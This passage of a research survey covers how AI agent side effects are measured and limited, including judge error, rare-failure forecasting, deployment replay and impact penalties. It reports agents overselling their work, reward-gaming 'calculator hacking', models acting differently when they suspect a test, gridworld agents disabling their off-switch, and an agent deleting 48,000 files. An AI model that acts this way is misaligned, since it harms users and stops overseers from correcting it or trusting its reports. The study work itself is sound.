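Telling 0.99 from 0.98 takes a lot of human labels. By the rule of three, a judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which is more than the whole 2% in the example. Human reviewers would have to check thousands of clean sessions to estimate the rate precisely, which is expensive because the transcripts are long. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing.

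*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, reports typical error rates for a model judge, which was tested on whether it could tell if two review comments were similar. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 0.968. That is respectable for common outcomes but useless for an event the judge flags in 2% of cases, because a false positive rate of about 3% could account for all of those flags.

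The study also accounts for clustering and judge error together. It draws a new sample of 82 papers from the original 82, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the comparisons from each paper together. It then redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from the small calibration set and applies the correction. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For coding agents, the same procedure would resample whole users. In a study like Transluce's, the user with 41 cases would be missing from about 37% of the new samples and appear more than once in about 26%, so the interval would reflect how much the estimate depends on that one person.

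Transluce does not give a sensitivity or specificity for its judge, so readers can't apply the correction to its results. A false-alarm rate of 1.8% would explain all the severe overselling in SWE-chat, although the checks on severe verdicts make such a high rate unlikely. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% would explain all of Anthropic's 0.8%.

A monitor that never flags anything can't be used to estimate the rate of defects, even with a correction. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used automatically generated conversations to study an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that could block a release flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, zero flags in 100 conversations means that the check flags at most about 3% of conversations, but this doesn't limit the rate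 of defects.

A model judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the release check never read the judge's notes or scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The problem was mostly in how the developers had connected the software. Before accepting a clean monitoring report, a reader should therefore ask whether the monitor has ever caught a known side effect.

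METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI systems, released 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks because researchers lacked public data for measuring how accurate monitors are.

### Forecasting events too rare for a test

The rule of three gives a ceiling but no forecast. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures in a large deployment from a test in which none occurred. They use the fact that a model's output varies. A request may lead to a failure once in 3,000 attempts, so a single attempt will almost certainly look safe. The probability of failure for a particular request is its elicitation probability, and measuring it yields more information than recording a pass. The method has four steps:

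1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test request, either by running it many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a specified bad output.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
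4. Extend the line to the rarer requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

If the straight line is right, −ln *p* for the riskiest request in a group shrinks by the same factor each time the group grows tenfold. In the following invented example, it halves.

| Requests | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Its chance of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Test |
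| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |

A system that looks safe on 1,000 requests may therefore, after deployment, receive a request on which it fails more than one time in eight. The result is sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase divided −ln *p* by 1.6 instead of 2, starting from the same value at 1,000 requests, the last forecast would be 4.4%.

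Jones, Tong and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on power-seeking actions, among other behaviours. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000, forecasts for the riskiest request were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

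An error by a factor of 50 is large, but the test alone would have given no forecast. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the requests in use, which stops being true when a product reaches new users. It also assumes that the most dangerous requests continue the pattern of the ten riskiest in the test. If the worst cases involve something the test doesn't contain, such as Windows junctions, the line doesn't account for them.

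Side effects of agents are also harder to measure this way. In most of their experiments, Jones, Tong and colleagues could directly calculate the probability that a model would produce a specified text. An agent can delete the wrong folder through many different sequences of tool calls, so a tester would have to repeat the whole job thousands of times to detect a 1-in-3,000 chance of that happening.

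### Replaying real conversations before release

Another approach is to test a model on real requests instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses before releasing a model. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A judge model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers can check the forecast by running the same judge on real conversations with it.

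The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, those prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while the replay did so 92% of the time.

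Predicting the rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change from the last model in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall. That simple forecast was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

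Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the replay environment. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in what users ask, most of the large errors remained. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

Side effects are hard to measure by replaying conversations, because an agent's actions depend on the files, messages and tools around it. To replay a request to tidy a mailbox, the tester needs the mailbox as it was at that moment. Williams and colleagues report promising results with simulated tools, including for agents used inside OpenAI. But their main study excluded OpenAI's coding agent, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, and it replayed only one reply per conversation. Its categories, such as deceiving the user about tool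 use, overlap only partly with side effects.

Outside evaluators can try a version of the method without private logs. OpenAI reports that replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection, gave forecasts that had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates. WildChat is unrepresentative because its conversations are older and its users chose to share them, but even such a sample can help distinguish common failures from rare ones.

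### Who and what the samples leave out

The volunteers who contributed to SWE-chat may be more careful than other developers because strangers can read their transcripts, or more adventurous because they adopt new tools early. The bias could therefore raise or lower the estimated rate of side effects, and a larger sample of the same kind of people would not remove it.

Missing sessions can distort an estimate as much as unusual users can. Baumann and colleagues give the average session a success score of 73.2 out of 100, but they calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without being captured and deserved a score of zero. Missing sessions could also skew side effect rates. If 1.8% of captured sessions contained severe overselling, but 20% of all sessions went uncaptured and 5% of those contained it, the overall rate would be 2.4%.

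People who write about their own experience are an even more selective sample. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* acknowledges that giving agents difficult, hard-to-check work makes such failures more common and more visible. Reports like this help show what can go wrong, but how often a failure appears in them mostly reflects who is writing.

Estimates based on transcripts miss any harm that the transcripts don't record. If an agent breaks a service that another team uses, the complaint may arrive long after the session has ended. Transluce also found that some sessions stopped early and that users sometimes withdrew their complaints, which made the consequences hard to judge.

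Both users and models change while researchers collect data. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers who leave the coding to the agent may inspect less of the code, so more side effects could go unnoticed even if agents improved. Transluce's SWE-chat results mostly concern Claude Opus 4.6 (3,741 of the 4,788 sessions judged for overselling), so a customer can't learn much from them about a model released since.

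### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The effect on the measured rate depends on how often this happens. For example, if a model suspects a test in 60% of test runs, and causes side effects in 0.5% of those runs and 2% of the others, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.1%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the real rate would be 2%, almost twice as high.

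A test could also overestimate the rate of side effects. An agent that decides a database is fake may delete it more readily than a real one, which would make the agent look more dangerous than it is. Some mistakes may depend little on whether the agent suspects a test. An agent that doesn't realise a folder leads to live files will delete them in a test or in real use, unless suspicion makes it check more carefully.

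Realistic inputs address this problem better than discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. The remaining scenarios may be easier or more ordinary, and a model can be suspicious without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in their replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Replaying agents' work realistically is harder, since a mailbox with three messages or a server with an odd name can reveal the test.

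### What would a fair comparison need?

Existing field data can't be used to rank agents, because each agent does different work. In SWE-chat, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, exactly one system answered each prompt. In Transluce's SWE-chat sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold in 62.2% of 37 sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.4% of 46, but developers may have chosen the two models for different jobs. The samples are also small. Sampling error alone gives Opus 4.7 a 95% interval of about 9% to 31%. Transluce warns against comparing the models and says a proper comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each one.

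The tasks should be a random sample of real requests, each with a copy of the files or accounts as they were at the start. Every agent would get the same tools, permissions and instructions, and attempt each task several times. The record would have to include every change the agent made and a list of the changes it was authorised to make, written by people who don't know which agent they are judging. A company could also assign incoming requests to agents at random, which avoids building copies but exposes real users to the agents' mistakes.

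The judge needs checking separately for each agent. In the earlier example, a 0.01 drop in specificity cut the estimated rate from 1.3% to zero. If the judge's specificity differs that much between two agents, the same flag rate corresponds to different true rates. This could happen if one agent writes long, apologetic reports that the judge often mistakes for confessions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the correction separately to each version it compares, for the same reason. Small differences are also fragile, since changing seven of 600 labels would erase one of the effects the paper measured.

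Human reviewers should therefore label a random sample of each agent's sessions, including those the judge did not flag. Checking only flagged sessions reveals false alarms but not how many side effects the judge missed.

Finally, the sample has to be large enough. A comparison needs about 2,300 independent sessions per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between side-effect rates of 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 for rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. Clusters of similar sessions and mistakes by the judge would increase both numbers, while giving both agents the same tasks could reduce them. Companies with millions of users have enough sessions, but outside researchers would need those companies to share both the side effects and the number of sessions, calls and users behind each count.

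## Can an agent avoid side effects that nobody listed?

A fair test of side effects requires somebody to write down which changes each task permits. Preventing side effects is harder, because designers would have to list every change to avoid. Amodei and colleagues considered impact penalties as a way to do without that list. The agent still earns its reward for the task but loses some reward for any change to the world, so it has a reason to go around a vase in its path even if nobody told it to avoid breaking vases.

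Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

*r*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) − β · *d*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>; *s′*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *r* is the ordinary task reward, *s′* is the baseline state used for comparison, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot banned from doing anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. With a penalty, the robot can make the omelette if the reward is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. It still avoids walking through the vase, because the penalty for breaking it is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds.

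### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, and it works well if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to prevent that, which researchers call interference. An office agent with the same baseline might try to stop colleagues from editing their own files.

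The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can remove this deviation by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

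*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and can't reduce that penalty by undoing the rescue.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is to compare two simulations, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it waits, with the agent idle from then on in both.

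*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the remedy fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so it has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends going back to the inaction baseline, under which the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door. But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent, so a baseline can't distinguish them unless something else marks the rescue as the purpose of the task.

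Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that, under a stepwise baseline, the least disruptive action for a self-driving car might be to stop steering. Krakovna and colleagues give a related example of a car on a winding road. If the car would crash whenever the agent did nothing, the coffee inside would spill anyway, so the agent is not penalised for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to define sensible default behaviour for each kind of task.

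### Measuring lost options

The agent also needs a way to measure deviation. One option is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. For any two states *x* and *y*, the reachability of *y* from *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>*N*</sup>]

where *N* is the number of steps needed to get from *x* to *y* under the policy π, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

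A penalty of 1 − *R* for the baseline state is insensitive to scale. It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability solves this by looking at every state in the set *S* and averaging the losses:

*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s*; *s′*) = (1 ÷ |*S*|) · Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

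Each further broken vase puts more states out of reach and adds to the penalty. States that become easier to reach count as zero.

Suppose a robot stands on the left of a room and has to get to the right. It can go straight across in one move, which breaks a vase, or go around the side in two moves. The robot has three possible positions and the vase is either intact or broken, so there are six states. The table compares waiting with going straight across, for γ = 0.9.

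| State | Reachability after waiting | Reachability after going straight across | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side, vase intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right, vase intact | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Left, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Side, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2.71, so the penalty is 2.71 ÷ 6, or about 0.45. The two moves of the detour have smaller penalties, about 0.05 and 0.03, because the robot moves away from some states but can still reach all of them.

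Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Each goal *i* has a value *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*), the most reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the absolute changes compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

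penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty ÷ scale, where λ is the penalty's weight and the scale is usually the sum of the values after doing nothing. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the same room, the robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if achieved immediately and 10% less for every step of delay. For simplicity, we calculate these values from the state after the first move.

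| Auxiliary goal | Value after waiting | Value after going straight across | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be on the right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Be on the left with the vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Have a broken vase | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Going straight across lowers the agent's score by about 0.43, which is the penalty of 1.2 divided by the scale of 2.8. The two moves of the detour lower it by about 0.18 in total.

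The robot's choice now depends on the weight. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right, loses 0.1 for each move and loses nothing for waiting. Under relative reachability, the robot goes straight across if β is below about 0.27, takes the detour if β is between 0.27 and about 10.4, and stays where it is if β is higher. With these three auxiliary goals, the useful range for λ is about 0.4 to 4.6.

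Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining the ability to pursue goals, as well as for losing it, because a penalty for losses alone would allow the agent to disable its off-switch. An agent that does this can pursue almost every goal better than it could after being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains may also discourage useful changes.

The random goals don't have to include the one people care about. Turner and colleagues argue that spilling paint or breaking equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the designer's real one. The penalty for easily reversed changes is also limited. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove that if an agent can reliably get between two states in at most *k* steps either way, no goal's value can differ between them by more than 1 −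 γ<sup>*k*</sup> of the maximum, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and *k* is 2, the limit is 19% of the maximum.

### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues derived a third method in 2020 from the question of why side effects matter. Their answer is that people will want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

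*r*<sub>aux</sub>(*s*) = β · *D*(*s*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*i*) · *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is γ<sup>*n*</sup> if its goal is *n* steps away. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Every state is equally likely to be the next goal, so nobody has to choose the future tasks. Rewarding the agent only for being able to return to its starting state is a special case with a single future task.

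This version leads to interference because some future tasks involve the sushi, which gives the agent a reason to take it from the customer. To prevent this, the method also follows an imaginary agent that has done nothing from the start. If the imaginary agent is *n′* steps from the goal, the real one receives the smaller of γ<sup>*n*</sup> and γ<sup>*n′*</sup>. The imaginary agent can't serve sushi that the customer has already eaten, so the real agent gets no reward for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes any incentive to interfere in a deterministic world (one without chance events). In such a world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

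### What happened in the gridworlds

Researchers first tested these methods in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids of squares. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in the sushi restaurant, the world with the rescued vase, and one where a box blocks the way to the goal. In the box world, the agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The results for discounted relative reachability match the arguments about baselines.

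| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline also passed all three tests. The simpler measure, which tracks how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline.

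In these experiments, the penalty had two advantages that it would lack in real use. A perfect simulator computed what would happen if the agent did nothing. The researchers also tried eight values of β for each method and world, and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure that included the side effect. A designer who had such a measure could train the agent on it instead.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds in 2019, and the full version passed all five. An ordinary agent failed three. A version of relative reachability that used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses failed two. It disabled the off-switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the baseline and to counting only losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass with their own choices for both. They used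 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the box test.

The version that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because the impact measure understated the effect of disabling the switch. The agent had two steps in which to disable it. If the agent earned 1 for every step it stayed on, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.996, disabling the switch at once was worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it was worth 249. The measured impact was therefore 1, although the real choice was between running indefinitely and being switched off.

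Turner and colleagues also found that the agent never finished its task when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled the scale and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This requires a safe place to test each setting, but not a hidden score.

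The 2020 experiments on future tasks set β by a similar rule, using the highest value that still let the agent do its task. They added puzzles in which the agent collects coins among boxes that can get stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
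| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The method in the second row fails in the coin puzzles because collecting a coin is irreversible. After taking one, the agent has lost the reward for reversibility and has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact version of the future-tasks method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network version could handle three boxes but left about one side effect per episode.

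### SafeLife and larger worlds

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife because agents can pass a small hand-made test without learning anything general. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, but none for sparing the fragile green patterns nearby. The test measures how many of those green patterns the agent disrupts.

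The side-effect score compares the grid after each run with a copy in which the agent never acted. The test averages 1,000 further states of each grid, then measures how much living matter would have to move, appear or vanish to turn one average into the other. It uses averages because some levels contain random growth, so any two runs would differ even without an agent.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In static levels this reduced side effects somewhat, but they remained common, and when the penalty was given more weight the agents stopped doing their tasks. The agents did much worse in levels with random growth, because the growth kept increasing the penalty. Some agents destroyed the sources of new life to stop them from changing the grid, which is another example of interference.

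A year later, Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, where a level can have billions of states. They let an agent wander at random, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent thus tried to preserve its ability to pursue an arbitrary goal. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

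| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one meaningless goal worked, and nobody could fully explain why. Using four or eight goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. Agents with the simple starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects on two of the static tasks, but they earned less reward, and they usually earned none on tasks with random growth.

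The main experiment tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, so it doesn't show that they would avoid side effects on new levels. In a separate test with a new level every episode, some settings still reduced side effects without lowering the reward. Turner and colleagues didn't test the method on SafeLife's navigation tasks or its harder removal tasks. The method reduces side effects only after training, so an agent can still do damage while it learns.

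### What has been done since

Later researchers have mostly changed one part of the method at a time. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal, aiming to reuse that agent across tasks, and reports results on levels that the agents had not trained on. It gives up some generality because the safety agent needs a side-effect signal to train on.

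*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies the idea of future tasks to robots that do one job after another. In one example, a robot has to move block A to a red area, but block F is in the way. A short-sighted planner puts F in the blue area, where block B has to go in the next job, so the robot has to move F again. A planner that estimates the effort of likely future jobs puts F in the white area instead, which takes slightly more effort at first. This method protects only the kinds of job included in that estimate.

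*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from learned values to arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts the penalty weight λ during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. In principle, a language model could supply the score, so the agent would not have to learn a value for every goal by trial and error.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the world without the agent as the dividing line between benefit and harm. That line alone can't separate a broken vase from a disaster, so they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a world of randomly placed blocks where a city used to stand. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η if

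*V* ≤ η*V*<sup>⊥</sup> + (1 − η)*V*<sup>∅</sup>

where *V*<sup>∅</sup> is the value without the agent and *V*<sup>⊥</sup> is the value of the unrelated course of events. In their gridworld example these values are 7.8 and 0. An agent that lowered the value to 7.7 would have done harm to a degree of about 0.01, while one that lowered it to 3.9 would have undone half of what people had. The definition helps researchers to say how bad an outcome is, but it isn't a method for avoiding one, and computing it requires knowing what people want.

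Despite this work, impact penalties have not advanced far beyond simple simulations. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) concludes that they apply only to relatively simple environments, such as gridworlds, because they depend on observing the state of the world. Osogami instead proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own, since an agent can always observe its own actions.

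### Protecting other people's options

The penalties above measure what the agent itself could still do, which can be a poor guide to what other people have lost. A delivery robot parked on a wheelchair ramp has lost almost no options, because it can drive away at any time, but a wheelchair user at the bottom can't get up the ramp.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead includes in an agent's reward a summary of other people's prospects when the agent finishes. The agent doesn't need to know who those people are, only a range of things they might want and how likely each is. The paper calls the weights on the agent's own reward and on this summary "caring coefficients". Depending on how they are set, the agent can be anything from selfish to indifferent to its own task. The kitchen robot that learned to put dishes back in the right cupboards used a later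 form of this method, which also took account of what people know.

The choice of summary matters. Suppose the next person to use a workshop is equally likely to be a carpenter or a gardener, and that the carpenter's prospects are now worth 7 and the gardener's 5. The robot can leave the workshop in a state that changes these values to 10 and 2, or to 6 and 5.

| Summary | 10 and 2 | 6 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
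| Average | 6 | 5.5 |
| Worst case | 2 | 5 |
| Average, with no credit for improvements | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A robot that maximises the average harms the gardener to benefit the carpenter. Either of the other two summaries prevents this. The last summary is closest to an impact penalty, because it counts harm but gives the robot no reason to help.

The agent is scored on other people's prospects only when it finishes, so it might put off finishing if it expects them to be bad. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't be the best strategy if the agent loses some reward at every step, later rewards count in full and the agent can always finish. They also give a version of the method for people who act at the same time as the agent. In their simulated workshop, an agent might spend all day carrying a tool it no longer needs. Sharing in other people's rewards gives the agent a reason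 to return the tool.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe similar methods for symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using explicit statements about the world, such as "this square has oil on it". In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can do better by cleaning a few squares as it goes. The planner can minimise any of the following:

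- the number of goals that others can no longer reach by any means;
- the number of goals that others can no longer reach if they keep to their usual behaviour;
- the number of statements about the world that change.

The last option needs no information about the beaver or the raccoon, but it treats a harmless change as seriously as a harmful one. All three options depend on a description that mentions oil. Klassen and colleagues wrote that description by hand, and they warn that planners will increasingly learn their descriptions from data. Someone who sets a goal may then not know what the description contains, and so may not think to protect the things in it. But a rich learned description might also include side effects that the person would never have thought of.

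Considering others can also conflict with limiting impact. In *Be Considerate* and *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent takes other agents' interests into account, and the second paper suggests that this probably complements a general impact penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a combination of the two in gridworlds based on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child inside it. The agent has an empathy reward, which it calculates by imagining itself in the other person's position, and an impact penalty based on random goals.

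In one level, the vat with the person inside stood on the shortest path to the goal. An ordinary agent smashed it on its way, freeing the person, in 98.7% of runs. With the penalty alone, the agent left the vat intact in nearly all runs and rescued the person in only 0.3%. With the empathy reward as well, it rescued the person in 99.8%. When the vat was empty, the agent with both terms left it intact in 99.2% of runs. The agents had learned what being trapped was like by getting stuck in vats themselves, and most harms can't be learned that way. Even so, the 0.3% rescue rate shows the risk of using an impact penalty alone.

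### What an office agent would need

An impact penalty does not count changes to anything missing from the state description, like the rug in the earlier example. If the robot's description left out the vase, the room would have only three states. Going straight across would then have a relative reachability penalty of 0.03 and the detour 0.07, so the penalty would favour breaking the vase. A language-model agent sees only some of the systems it affects, and even those have too many states for the exact methods. A mailbox with 100 emails, each either read or unread, has about 10<sup>30</sup> states, even without counting folders, replies or recipients.

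The agent also needs to predict what would happen if it did nothing. This is easy in a static gridworld but harder in an office, where leaving the outage email unanswered may lose the company a customer, or a colleague may answer it a minute later. The agent must predict the results of its own actions too, and if it thinks it is deleting a disposable copy, it will predict a small impact. The penalty would therefore have done little to save the 48,000 files behind the Windows junctions unless something had corrected the agent's mistaken belief about what it was deleting.

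The penalty's weight is hard to choose because a request such as "reply to the customer" comes with no numerical reward to compare the penalty with. Developers could add a penalty during training, or block actions whose penalty exceeds a threshold. Either way, a single setting has to cover both jobs that require drastic changes, such as closing an account, and jobs in which such changes would be disastrous.

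Even a perfect penalty would help with only some of the side effects that tests have found. It should discourage an agent from cancelling a whole series of meetings when cancelling one would do, or from emptying a file that has no backup. It would do little about an unrequested comment on a ticket, which is easy to delete, or about ambiguity, the largest source of unauthorised changes in the office tests. Forwarding the wrong "Q3 Plan" has roughly the same measured impact as forwarding the right one, because neither email can be unsent. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the user meant, so other researchers try to learn penalties from people's feedback.

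### Three requirements, and the replies

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method for minimizing side effects must meet three requirements before anyone relies on it in the real world. They have in mind a future AI system as capable as people at most things. They assess relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks, and find that none of these methods meets all three requirements. They present arguments but no experiments.

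Schimpf and Fluri's first requirement is that guarantees be in place before the agent acts in the real world. All three methods need a warm-up period in which the agent learns what it can reach or achieve. If it learns in a simulator, the lessons may not carry over, and if it learns in the real world, nothing protects the world in the meantime. Schimpf and Fluri give attainable utility preservation some credit here for its mathematical results, but those mainly show that learning eventually converges and that the weight has predictable effects, so they offer little assurance about the agent's first actions.

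The method must also work when the agent can't observe everything and when small errors grow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, an idle agent can't be simulated accurately far into the future. Schimpf and Fluri consider this problem worst for the future tasks method, which simulates the idle agent from the beginning, while the stepwise methods start from the latest step. Attainable utility preservation may work better when the agent can't observe everything, because it needs only a way to estimate values.

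Their most disputed requirement is that a method must allow some drastic actions. They imagine a well-meaning AI system that has to stop somebody from building a hostile one. A penalty that applies equally to good and bad drastic actions would prevent the well-meaning system from intervening.

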